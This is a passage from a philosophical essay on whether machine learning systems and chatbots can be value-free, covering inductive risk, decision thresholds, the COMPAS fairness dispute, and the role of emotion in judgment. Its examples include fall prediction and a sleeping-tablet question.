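The dispute is then about which standards of inference are acceptable. In 1962 Kuhn argued that scientists can judge a method only by the standards of their own research tradition, and Imre Lakatos complained that this made theory choice a matter of mob psychology. In 1977 Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists of any tradition could look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with accepted theories), scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The list allowed defenders of the value-free ideal to admit that evidence is not enough while still keeping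 moral and political values out. On their view, an engineer could settle every open design question by appealing to these epistemic values.

Johnson's last step draws on Helen Longino, who argued in the mid-1990s that the qualities on Kuhn's list are not purely epistemic. Longino compared them with qualities that feminist scientists had favoured: agreement with observation, novelty, variety in the kinds of things a theory recognises, complex interaction between those things, usefulness for human needs, and a wider distribution of power. Some of these conflict with qualities on Kuhn's list. Novelty favours theories that break with accepted ones, so it conflicts with consistency, and recognising many kinds of things conflicts with simplicity. Johnson finds two arguments in this comparison.

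Johnson's "justification argument" concerns the reasons for preferring one list to the other. Feminists choose novelty because accepted theories have helped hide the oppression of women. People who insist on consistency with those theories help keep it hidden, whether or not they mean to. If the engineer defends Kuhn's list as epistemic, he assumes what he had to show. If he gives a further reason, someone can ask him to justify that too. She expects him to end up appealing to the program's purpose and social setting, which are not purely epistemic.

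The constitutive argument concerns what a quality such as simplicity amounts to in a particular setting. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping drug that the US regulator approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average sex differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research on driving revealed that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make them dangerous drivers. According to Johnson, the researchers treated the male body as the standard case because they valued simplicity, and a theory with one kind of patient is simpler than a theory with two. In a society that already put men first, preferring the simpler theory meant putting men first too. She compares this to how a postcode can stand in for race in a data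 set.

The example is weak evidence that simplicity is political. Simplicity favours a single dose, but not the man's dose over the woman's, so the choice of standard body must have come from somewhere else. The assumption that one dose suited everyone was also false, and researchers who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it once they had compared the sexes. Johnson could reply that scientists have to decide which differences to look for, and that a taste for simplicity made this one easy to miss. That is plausible, but it makes social values a cause of the mistake, which everyone can still recognise by the standard of accuracy.

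### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that non-epistemic judgments enter the design of learning algorithms, but he doubts that her argument establishes this. If Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies induction, then moral and political values don't justify it either. So a lack of epistemic justification does not by itself show that other values must take its place. Johnson suggests that people have to stop giving reasons somewhere, and that where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes an account of justification on which designers must actively make that decision.

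He also thinks that learning algorithms have better epistemic support than her argument suggests. He separates general learning rules, which are the same for every subject, from the assumptions about a particular subject that designers add to them. One general rule is Bayes's rule for revising probabilities. For two competing hypotheses it can take this form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if one hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the data if the other is true)

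Suppose the doctor considers the medicine rule three times as likely as the age rule before she sees the four records. Both rules imply exactly the falls that occurred, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If one of the two rules must be true, the probability that the mother will fall is 1 in 4. A colleague who starts from odds of 1 to 3 gets 3 in 4 from the same records. Their answers differ only because their starting odds differ, but each doctor could defend her odds with medical reasons.

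The defences of Bayes's rule itself don't depend on anyone's politics. People whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens, and related arguments apply to how they revise those beliefs. Critics answer that avoiding bad bets is a practical aim, not an epistemic one. Theorems also show that, under certain conditions, people who start from different odds come to agree as evidence accumulates.

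Another general rule is to take a limited set of candidate rules and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. If the set is simple enough, and past and future cases are independent draws from the same source, this method will probably find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in the set, given enough data. If every rule in the set is bad, the chosen rule will be bad too. But simplicity has an epistemic justification here, because the guarantee depends on it. An engineer on a politically sensitive project can appeal to this theorem as well as anyone else.

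Sterkenburg's practical example is a program for reading handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. They chose a network structure that suited images, because a detector for a small feature is likely to be useful all over the image, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. They restricted the program in this way to make it more accurate on new handwriting, and their reasons were facts about shapes.

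Even so, they had to make choices that the facts did not settle. Their training method needed a measure of error that changes smoothly, so they used the average squared error instead of the more obvious count of misread digits. They also had to pick starting values for the network and accept zip codes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, as a good enough sample of handwriting. Sterkenburg concludes that every real learning algorithm involves non-epistemic judgments alongside epistemic ones. He bases this on how people build such systems, not on a general argument from underdetermination.

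How far this supports Johnson's view depends on what counts as a value. Saving computer time is a non-epistemic aim but hardly a moral one, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether it belongs with the social and ethical values Johnson has in mind. He thinks those values probably play a role too, because designers cannot neatly separate the algorithm from earlier decisions about what the program is for and which errors matter most.

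The theorem about simple sets of rules also gives less support to current systems than to the digit reader. Modern networks have so many adjustable numbers that classical theory gives reason to avoid them, but they do well on new cases, and theorists cannot yet fully explain why. A company that calls its language model objective therefore has to rely more on the model's track record than on a proof.

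### Which influences are acceptable

If values enter anyway, people need a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Holman and Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, sorted the proposals for science by where they look for legitimacy, and Streppel (2024), in *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, applied their scheme to machine learning. The proposals judge an influence by one of the following:

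- The value itself: fairness may shape a system, for example, but racism may not.
- The consequences: any value is acceptable as long as the system performs well.
- The role in reasoning: Heather Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to stand in for evidence.
- The expectations of others: a choice is acceptable if it follows standards that other people expect the researchers to meet.
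- The social system: values are acceptable if the whole community or institution that does the research meets certain conditions.

Work on machine learning has mostly judged values directly or by their consequences. Both approaches have known problems. People in a diverse society disagree about which values matter most, and a system can score well on technical tests but still harm its users.

Streppel proposes that any acceptable strategy must at least produce systems that suit their purpose and setting. A medical program may be accurate everywhere and still fail in a region where doctors trust it too much or too little. She also describes a program that rates the sentiment of job applications, counting "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. It could measure sentiment perfectly and still be a poor way to choose staff.

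This test helps expose systems that nobody has fitted to their users, but it takes the purpose as given. A program that predicts falls could suit an insurer who wants to turn away frail customers. Streppel accepts that people should reject some purposes outright, but deciding which ones requires a moral judgment that the test doesn't provide.

Other proposals ask developers to disclose their values, though developers can disclose only the value judgments they have noticed. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, recommend disclosure for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They argue that "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, so whoever selects the tasks for a test of intelligence also decides which abilities deserve praise. Nyrup's *Limits of value transparency in machine learning* (2022) describes the wider motive for disclosure,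 which is that long chains of technical decisions can hide value judgments from the non-experts who rely on the results.

### Value freedom as a direction

Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, defend the value-free ideal. They accept that science without non-epistemic values may be impossible and even undesirable, but hold that scientists should still act as if science should be value-free.

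They measure progress by the number of bifurcation points, places in an inference where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. Asking different questions does not create a bifurcation point. One economist may measure how many people cannot afford basic goods, and another how many have incomes far below everyone else's. The two contradict each other only if both claim to have measured the same thing, "poverty". Designers of an intelligence test could similarly report scores on named tasks without using the word "intelligence", though they would still have chosen tasks that somebody considers important.

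Scientists already have ways to remove bifurcation points. Random assignment and blinding take decisions away from researchers. Further evidence can satisfy people who disagree about how much proof to demand. Researchers can also report a probability instead of a verdict, or make the conclusion conditional on a value, as in the chatbot's advice that the man ought to choose the care home if he ought to choose the safest option. His sister could accept that statement however much she valued safety.

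All these methods have drawbacks. Some trials are too expensive or would harm the participants, and an answer with too many qualifications may be useless to someone who has to act. Menon and Stegenga therefore expect scientists to stop at a point where they cannot remove any more value influence without unacceptable drawbacks. Nobody can identify that point in advance, so scientists cannot aim for it from the start, even if doing so may seem more honest. For example, before Ronald Fisher introduced randomisation in experiments, researchers could hardly conceive of the bias that it removes. Menon and Stegenga compare this to a search for treasure that a friend has buried in a desert, at the reachable spot closest to a giant red rock. The searcher cannot reach the rock, which lies beyond a crevasse, and would not want to, because it is full of snakes, but she will find the treasure only by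 walking towards it.

The comparison explains why the ideal can guide research that never achieves it. But scientists can easily miss bifurcation points, which show up only when somebody disagrees. A team whose members all think alike may believe that its work is free of values only because it has not met anyone with different ones. Menon and Stegenga recognise this, and agree with Longino that research needs people with varied outlooks.

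### Objectivity through criticism

For Longino, objectivity belongs to communities, not to single minds or methods, and it comes in degrees. Individual researchers keep their values. What prevents those values from passing as plain fact is criticism from people who do not share them. She set out four conditions for such criticism in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and refined them in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

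- Venues: the community has recognised public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and gives criticism nearly as much weight as original research.
- Uptake: members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time because of it.
- Public standards: critics and defenders can appeal to shared standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: arguments count whoever makes them, and nobody prevails through wealth or political power, although differences in expertise still matter.

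Until the 1970s most primatologists were men, and they developed mistaken theories about how female primates reproduce and rank themselves. Feminist researchers helped to correct these theories. Longino concludes that the remedy for hidden values is more and different values, which she says "turns the value-free ideal upside down". Menon and Stegenga also see this history as a case of values counteracting other values. The feminist researchers' values led them to look for bias, but the resulting improvement was epistemic, because the theories became more accurate. This seems the better description of the result, while Longino better explains why the original researchers were unlikely to correct their theories on their own.

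A community could meet all four conditions and still agree on something false. Longino can reply that no other method of induction guarantees truth either. Her account implies that a chatbot cannot be objective on its own, however detached its answers sound. A developer comes closer to objectivity by letting outsiders test the system and changing it when their criticism is valid. The man could do something similar by showing the chatbot's reasoning to his sister. He distrusts her because of the house, but she may notice that the advice left out what their mother wants.

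## How the cost of errors enters a decision

Suppose the man and his sister accept that their mother has a 30 per cent chance of falling within a year. They can still disagree about whether that is high enough to treat her as someone who will fall. A false positive, or false alarm, would burden her with precautions she didn't need, while a false negative, or miss, would leave her unprotected when she fell. Inductive risk is the chance of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. Brown considers the argument from inductive risk the most influential objection to the value-free ideal, and arguably the strongest.

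### Rudner's argument

The best-known early version of this argument is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953; "qua" means "in the role of"). Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak, because defenders of the value-free ideal could accept that values guide the choice of problems and that real scientists have prejudices. He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgments.

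He argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence, because a defective buckle does little harm.

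Statisticians make this choice openly. In a standard significance test, researchers decide in advance how often they are willing to report an effect when there is none. Many choose 5 per cent, which means that if a drug does nothing, about one test in twenty will still seem to show that it works. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists the usual levels and says there is "nothing sacred" about them. A researcher who uses 5 per cent out of habit still accepts a particular risk of error, without asking whether it suits the case.

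Rudner proposed that scientists become more objective by working out exactly which value judgments an inquiry contains. He thought that scientists who made these judgments unconsciously left part of their method uncontrolled. He called the picture of the cold, emotionless scientist who mirrors the world "slightly juvenile".

### Errors before the conclusion

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended the argument to the earlier research steps of choosing methods, describing data and interpreting results. Her examples came from studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. In one, pathologists examining slides of rat livers had to decide whether ambiguous growths were cancerous. Counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out may expose the public to harm.

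Building a program that predicts falls involves similar decisions. A nurse may have written that a patient was "found sitting on the floor", and whoever prepares the training data has to decide whether that was a fall. If they count all such notes as falls, the program will predict more falls and raise more false alarms, but if they count none, it will miss more patients who fall. A hospital that buys the program may never find out which rule the developers used.

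Brown stresses that Douglas's argument differs from Rudner's because it depends on responsibility. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as other people, so they ought to consider the predictable consequences of their mistakes. When a mistake would predictably hurt someone, scientists cannot weigh the risk without judging how bad the injury would be. The argument therefore does not apply to research whose errors have no foreseeable effects outside science.

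Johnson applies the point to a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. If it switches on the lights in an office, 75 per cent accuracy is inconvenient but acceptable. In a self-driving car, the same program would need to be almost perfect. So an engineer who simply aims for accuracy still has to decide how accurate the program must be.

### Where to set the threshold

A simple calculation shows where costs enter the decision whether to flag a patient. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. "Risk" is the probability that the patient will fall.

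- If the hospital flags her, it makes a mistake only if she would not have fallen, so the expected cost is (1 − risk) × C_FP.
- If it does not flag her, it makes a mistake only if she falls, so the expected cost is risk × C_FN.

Flagging is better when risk × C_FN is greater than (1 − risk) × C_FP. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

flag if risk > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose one hospital considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Another hospital considers the two errors equally bad, so its threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. The mother's estimated risk is 0.3, so the first hospital flags her and the second does not. If a false alarm has a cost of 1, the expected cost of flagging her is 0.7 at both hospitals. The expected cost of not flagging her is 2.7 at the first and 0.3 at the second. Both hospitals used the same estimate and did the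 arithmetic correctly.

A flag might mean an alarm on her bed and a rule that she may not get up without a nurse. Her son, who thinks mainly of broken hips, would consider an unnecessary alarm a minor harm, while she might find it humiliating every day. The formula gives the right threshold for either view, but someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

A real hospital would also have to count the nursing time that correct flags take up, and someone who rejects the axioms of expected utility may reject the whole calculation. But a developer who leaves costs out of the design still builds them into the decision by setting a threshold. On these assumptions, a threshold is justified only if C_FN / C_FP, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, equals (1 − threshold) / threshold. A threshold of 0.2 therefore makes sense only if a miss is four times as bad as a false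 alarm. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 because it looks neutral amounts to treating the two errors as equally bad.

### The COMPAS dispute

A threshold can also distribute errors unevenly between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges across the United States used the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. As Johnson recounts, ProPublica compared more than seven thousand scores with rearrest records from the following two years. The program wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its mistakes about white defendants were more often to label people low risk who were later rearrested.

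Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, in the sense that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right, because they measured fairness differently. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled high-risk, while Northpointe measured how many of the people labeled high-risk reoffended. Later that year the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, proved that a program usually cannot satisfy both standards.

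### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's proof rests on an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program nevertheless flags.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
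- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.

The identity follows from counting people. The program correctly flags a share of the group equal to p × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group falsely flagged. Dividing that share by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

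Suppose a program flags people it predicts will reoffend. In each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend, and it misses 30 per cent of reoffenders. Half of group A reoffend, compared with 30 per cent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 600 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 126 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 84 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 420 |
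| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

In both groups, the program makes two false flags for every three correct ones. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags and therefore more false ones, which are spread over fewer people who would not reoffend. Someone in group A who would not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who would not, although the program is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard.

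The designers could reduce the false positive rate in group A to 20 per cent, but then the program's miss rate or the accuracy of its flags would have to change. If flags were still right 60 per cent of the time, the program would miss 70 per cent of group A's reoffenders. If it still missed only 30 per cent of them, flags would be right 78 per cent of the time in group A, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending there than in group B.

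The theorem shows that PPV, FPR and FNR cannot all be equal across two groups with different base rates, as long as some flags are right and some are wrong. This applies to human judges too. Some programs can still be fairer than others, since one program can be worse than another on every measure. Better prediction also reduces the conflict between the measures. If 90 per cent of flags were right and the program missed only 10 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, the FPR would be 10 per cent in group A and about 4 per cent in group B.

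No theorem determines which measure should give way. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care most about the false positive rate, because it is the rate at which people like him are wrongly flagged. A judge may care more about how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, since she sees the flag without knowing the future. Johnson points out that people who want to equalise false positives are arguing from inductive risk. They think wrongly flagging black defendants does so much harm that courts should demand stronger evidence before treating them as high risk. She cites the philosopher Clinton Castro's observation that black people already suffer disproportionate harm in the American criminal justice system. If a false flag harms some people more than others, the threshold formula gives them different thresholds, which conflicts with treating equal scores alike.

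Defenders of COMPAS also appeal to risk, arguing that judges without such tools would probably make more biased decisions. Researchers can investigate the factual part of this claim by comparing courts, but the usual data record rearrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, even the base rates in the calculation are distorted.

The statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum used this problem to justify a program whose predictions have the same distribution for black and white defendants. They left policymakers and ethicists to judge whether that was the right standard. Johnson approves of leaving an explicit place for moral judgment in the design but doubts that one standard suits every case. For example, women commit fewer crimes than men, so a program that gave both sexes the same distribution of scores would probably treat women too harshly.

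### Reporting probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept hypotheses. He held that "the activity proper to the scientist is the assignment of probabilities". On this view, the chatbot or the hospital's program should report a risk of 0.3 without giving a verdict. The two hospitals and a family can then each apply their own threshold. Judges can use the same COMPAS score to refuse bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble. A false positive is much worse in the first case than in the second, so a single verdict could not suit both uses, though a probability might.

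Rudner had expected this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which might also be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. That distinction is reasonable for someone who only holds beliefs, but the hospital's program has to print a number that somebody will act on. If the number is wrong because of how the developers classified the notes about patients on the floor, nurses cannot correct it by choosing a better threshold.

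Brown adds that researchers make too many such decisions to pass them all on, and that the consequences often differ in kind. He criticises recent defenders of Jeffrey's approach for assuming that the inductive risks of earlier steps simply add up to the uncertainty of the final result. A probability can combine several sources of uncertainty but does not show whether an early mistake would cost money or injure a patient.

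Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, rejects Jeffrey's reply on the separate ground that scientists have to act on hypotheses in their own work. Before running a dangerous experiment, they must decide whether they are sure enough that it will not destroy the laboratory. One of his examples is the Trinity test of 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Some physicists had considered whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and in their first discussions none of them put the chance above about one in three million. In other work they would have ignored so small a chance, but here being wrong could have killed everyone on Earth.

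In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These advisers have to put results into a form that other people can use, which she argues involves value judgments.

Johnson grants that Jeffrey's reply may be stronger for algorithms than for scientists. People are poor at keeping their degrees of confidence consistent, and a computer might come closer to the ideal. COMPAS also seems to fit Jeffrey's division of labour, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners assigns the program to the assessment stage and leaves interpretation and planning to people. But studies have found that such scores influence judges' rulings, often widening disparities in sentencing. A developer who knows this cannot treat the score merely as an input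 to someone else's decision.

Johnson's main answer is that reporting only probabilities would rule out most of what people use these programs for. A car has to brake or not brake, and a spam filter has to put each message in a folder. Her argument against separating epistemic from other values would also apply to the methods that produce the probabilities. Even without that argument, Jeffrey's reply applies only to programs that stop at an estimate. It is good advice for those programs, because a hospital that knows the mother's risk is 0.3, rather than seeing only a red flag, can reconsider the threshold.

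### Whether costs distort the evidence

Hoyningen-Huene agrees with Rudner that scientists must make moral judgments about error, but denies that this makes science less objective. He too takes objectivity to mean freedom from distortion, so excluding values is only one possible way to achieve it, and we have to ask what each value does. In the Trinity case, the physicists' concern for humanity made them demand better evidence than usual. In his view, such values can raise scientific standards but never lower them. Doctors may try an unproven treatment on a patient who has no alternative, but everyone involved knows that scientists have not yet accepted it.

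The hospital with the threshold of 0.1 seems to be a counterexample. Its staff fear misses, so they treat the mother as someone who will fall even when the probability is much lower than the other hospital requires. Hoyningen-Huene could answer that they have raised the standard for declaring her safe, from a 50 to a 90 per cent chance of no fall. Both descriptions are correct, so whether the costs raise or lower the standard depends on which hypothesis we ask about. He could also say that flagging her is a precaution and not a scientific claim that she will fall, but this reply relies on a division between scientific claims and practical decisions much like the one he criticised in Jeffrey.

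His main conclusion does not depend on the claim that values only raise standards. The first hospital's fear of misses changed its threshold but not its estimate of 0.3. If its managers had been so afraid of lawsuits that they reported her risk as 0.6, their interests would have distorted the evidence. The same would be true if the sister exaggerated the risk because she wanted the house. An auditor can detect such distortion by checking whether about 30 per cent of patients with a score of 0.3 fall.

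Hoyningen-Huene sees a greater danger in the choice of topics. Each study in a field can be objective while the field as a whole gives a lopsided picture. He reports that up to three-quarters of the medicines doctors give to critically ill newborns have never been adequately studied, partly because experiments on babies raise moral problems. He also suspects that marketing researchers do far more to help companies sell than to help consumers buy. An AI system that accurately summarised every study in such a field could still mislead its users.

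### When a chatbot should answer

A language model faces a similar choice whenever it is unsure, because it can answer, hedge or decline. Suppose the man asks late at night whether his mother can take a sleeping tablet from the chemist with her usual medicines. Let C_wrong be the cost of a wrong answer and C_none the cost of no answer, and suppose that a right answer costs nothing. Answering is better than declining when (1 − confidence) × C_wrong is less than C_none, or:

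answer if confidence > 1 − C_none / C_wrong

Suppose a user asks whether a tablet is safe. If a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as no answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 95 per cent likely to be right. If the user asks who directed an old film, and a wrong answer is only twice as bad as none, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of question should therefore name the director but decline to say whether the tablet is safe.

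Developers can set this threshold without intending to. Suppose that during training a model gains one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then always raises its expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a wrong answer loses nineteen points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 95 per cent likely to be right. The first rule treats a confident mistake about the tablet as no worse than "I don't know", even though it looks more neutral because it contains no penalties.

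The model could hedge by telling the man that the two medicines are probably safe together but that he should ask a pharmacist. Brown describes a trade-off here between certainty and informativeness, and cites Kevin Elliott's principle that experts should not shift responsibility to others when their judgment could help. The man will stop reading the warnings if every answer comes with the same one, and he may give his mother the tablet anyway if the model declines to answer. Developers also have chatbots decline some questions to avoid taking sides, which is a separate reason from caution about error.

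Following Jeffrey, a developer could have the model give a probability with its answer and leave the decision to the user. This helps only if the probabilities match how often the model is right and the user knows what is at stake. A pharmacist who reads "80 per cent" will probably look the tablet up, whereas a tired son may take it as a yes. The model often has no information about which of them is asking, so a developer who sets one threshold for everybody has to decide how much to inconvenience the pharmacist in order to prevent a mistake by the son.

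## What emotion contributes to judgment

The man told the chatbot to leave feelings out. It could obey by dropping its sympathetic phrases and giving the same advice in a flat tone, or by ignoring his guilt about sending his mother to a care home or the distress she would feel there. Ignoring her distress may reverse the recommendation. Whether he is better off without the guilt depends on whether it is justified.

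People who ask for unemotional advice usually think of emotion as a source of error. Critics reply that removing it replaces one worldview with another. Their argument has four premises:

1. Judging what to do requires a sense of what matters, and how much.
2. In human beings, emotion supplies much of that sense.
3. A system that leaves emotion out must take its priorities from elsewhere, often from whatever is easy to measure.
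4. Those priorities are also a view of what matters.

A system without emotion therefore still judges from a worldview, which here means only a ranking of what matters. The ranking may be narrow, and perhaps nobody chose it deliberately.

The first premise follows from the gap between facts and recommendations. The fourth is also hard to deny, because leaving the mother's distress out of a calculation has the same result as giving it a weight of zero, unless the man plans to weigh it himself afterward. A weight of zero is correct only if her distress doesn't matter.

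The third premise describes a common failure that careful designers can avoid. Care homes record falls and bills because they have to, but few record whether a resident misses her garden. A program that learns from those records will favour safety and low costs. Still, researchers can measure distress with questionnaires, and a developer could add the answers to the program's data. The conclusion would still hold, because a program that learned from the answers would also have priorities. Most of the serious disagreement is about the second premise.

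### Emotion as a source of priorities

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People learn by reasoning which causes have which effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what will pay his debts, but if he cared about neither debts nor goods, the total would not move him to act. Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

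On this view, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Suppose the man dreads the care home because he thinks the staff tie residents to their beds. If he learns that they don't, his dread should go. If he knows all the facts and still can't bear the idea, he has made no mistake that reasoning could correct. Hume accepted the extreme consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

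Hume also explained why people believe they have judged without emotion. Some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people notice their effects more than any feeling and mistake them for reason. An official who believes she closed a dangerous bridge on logic alone may have acted from a calm concern for the people who cross it. If Hume is right, a calm manner is no evidence that a judgment is free of passion.

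Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgments of value about people and things that matter to someone's life and are not fully within that person's control. She rejects Hume's view that a passion in itself represents nothing, so that anger is no more about something than thirst is. Her main example is her grief for her mother, which contained the judgment that a person of enormous importance to her was gone. Such a judgment can be mistaken about the facts or about how much something matters, so people can give reasons for and against an emotion.

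Nussbaum adapted this theory from the ancient Stoics, who used it to argue for getting rid of emotion. They believed that virtue is the only real good. Grief and fear treat other things as good or bad, so the Stoics considered them false judgments that a wise person would not make. Their advice made sense given this view of value, which they stated openly. Anyone who thinks a mother's death is a real loss has to reject that view and needs a different reason for wanting to judge without grief.

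Jaggar (1989), in *Love and knowledge*, argues that emotions and values presuppose each other. Pride in a friend's achievement presupposes that the friend has done something admirable. She also finds it inconceivable that people without emotional responses would ever have come to value one state of affairs above another. This is a claim about where values come from, which she sketches without conclusive proof. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that every later judgment needs emotion. For example, a rule that a nurse writes out of compassion will still protect patients when a clerk applies it without feeling any.

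Jaggar's better argument for continuing to use emotion is that feelings can alert people to facts before they can explain what is wrong. She calls feelings that conflict with what a society expects "outlaw emotions", such as a woman's fear at sexual banter from men when others expect her to be flattered. Similarly, a woman might feel uneasy every time she visits a care home, and only later notice that the residents go quiet when one of the staff comes in. An adviser who ignored her unease until she had evidence would make that evidence harder to find.

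Jaggar accepts that such feelings can be self-deceptive or come from oppressive values, so she doesn't treat them as proof. She suggests that an emotion is appropriate if it is characteristic of a society in which everyone thrives, or helps to bring one about. She admits that this is extremely vague. It also means that people need some idea of thriving before they can tell which emotions to trust. She further claims that subordinated people's emotions are more likely to be appropriate, but this depends on her view that they see society with less distortion, which many philosophers dispute.

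### Reason as a masculine ideal

In *The Man of Reason* (1984), Genevieve Lloyd traced how Western philosophers since the Greeks had defined reason by contrast with whatever they associated with women. René Descartes, for example, offered a method of thinking that anyone could use, including women, but he sharply separated pure thought from the senses and everyday life. In a society where women ran the household, this made it easy to treat abstract thought as men's work, and feeling and the body as women's. Lloyd thought philosophers had built maleness into reason as an ideal of character, but she did not conclude that logic is different for women.

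Jaggar describes a related change in what people expected of reason. Plato compared emotions to horses and reason to the charioteer who steers them, so a person needed both. He and other Greek philosophers also thought that reason could discover what was good. With the rise of modern science in the seventeenth century, many thinkers came to see nature as a mechanism without value, and reason as able to work out means but not ends. A person who asks a machine for pure logic and expects it to tell him what to do holds this modern idea of reason, but still expects reason to discover what is good, as the Greeks did.

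Jaggar also argues that the ideal of the dispassionate investigator has a political function. Western societies expect women to show emotion and white men to hide it, so the ideal gives white men more authority. The more forcefully other people object, the more emotional they seem, and the easier they are to dismiss. Plumwood similarly criticized the opposition of reason and emotion. If the man calmly recites the risk of a fall while his mother shouts that she won't leave her house, a listener may think he is the reasonable one, even though she knows better than he does what she would lose by moving.

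A defender of objectivity can answer that a listener who treats composure as evidence is not being objective. Jaggar and Lloyd's history is still useful to that defender, because it identifies a mistake that an adviser trying to be impartial is likely to make.

### The case against relying on emotion

Immanuel Kant disagreed with Hume about the source of moral priorities. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a kind man whose own sorrows have ended his sympathy for others. Kant held that if this man still helps people because it is his duty, his action has a moral worth that it lacked when he helped because he enjoyed it. Sympathy leads to the right action only when the circumstances happen to be right. The philosopher Barbara Herman later gave the example of a passer-by who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy parcel at the back door of an art museum late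 at night, and who might, out of sympathy, help him steal a painting.

Kant believed that reason itself requires respect for persons, so an adviser without feelings could still have priorities. It is hard to derive that requirement from reason alone, as Korsgaard tried to do. Kant also later recommended visiting sickrooms and debtors' prisons to cultivate sympathy, because sympathy can help people do what the thought of duty alone might not lead them to do.

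The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a more practical complaint in *Against Empathy* (2014). He uses "empathy" to mean experiencing the world as you think someone else does, so that you feel their pain. He distinguishes this from cognitive empathy, which is understanding what others think and want, and from compassion, which he describes as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*).

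Bloom objects that empathy favours people who are near, familiar or easy to picture. *Against Empathy*, the American Scholar's review of his book on the subject, gives his example of a baby who has fallen down a well. People easily feel for the baby but struggle to feel for billions of people whom climate change will harm. His Wall Street Journal essay, *The Perils of Empathy* (2016), describes studies in which people asked to donate towards a drug that would save one child gave roughly as much as others asked to help save eight. When the researchers showed the single child's photograph and gave her name, people donated more for her than for the eight.

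In an experiment published in 1995 by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants read about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and could move her ahead of children in greater need. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up. A hospital that ran its waiting list this way would be unfair to children whose stories nobody had read.

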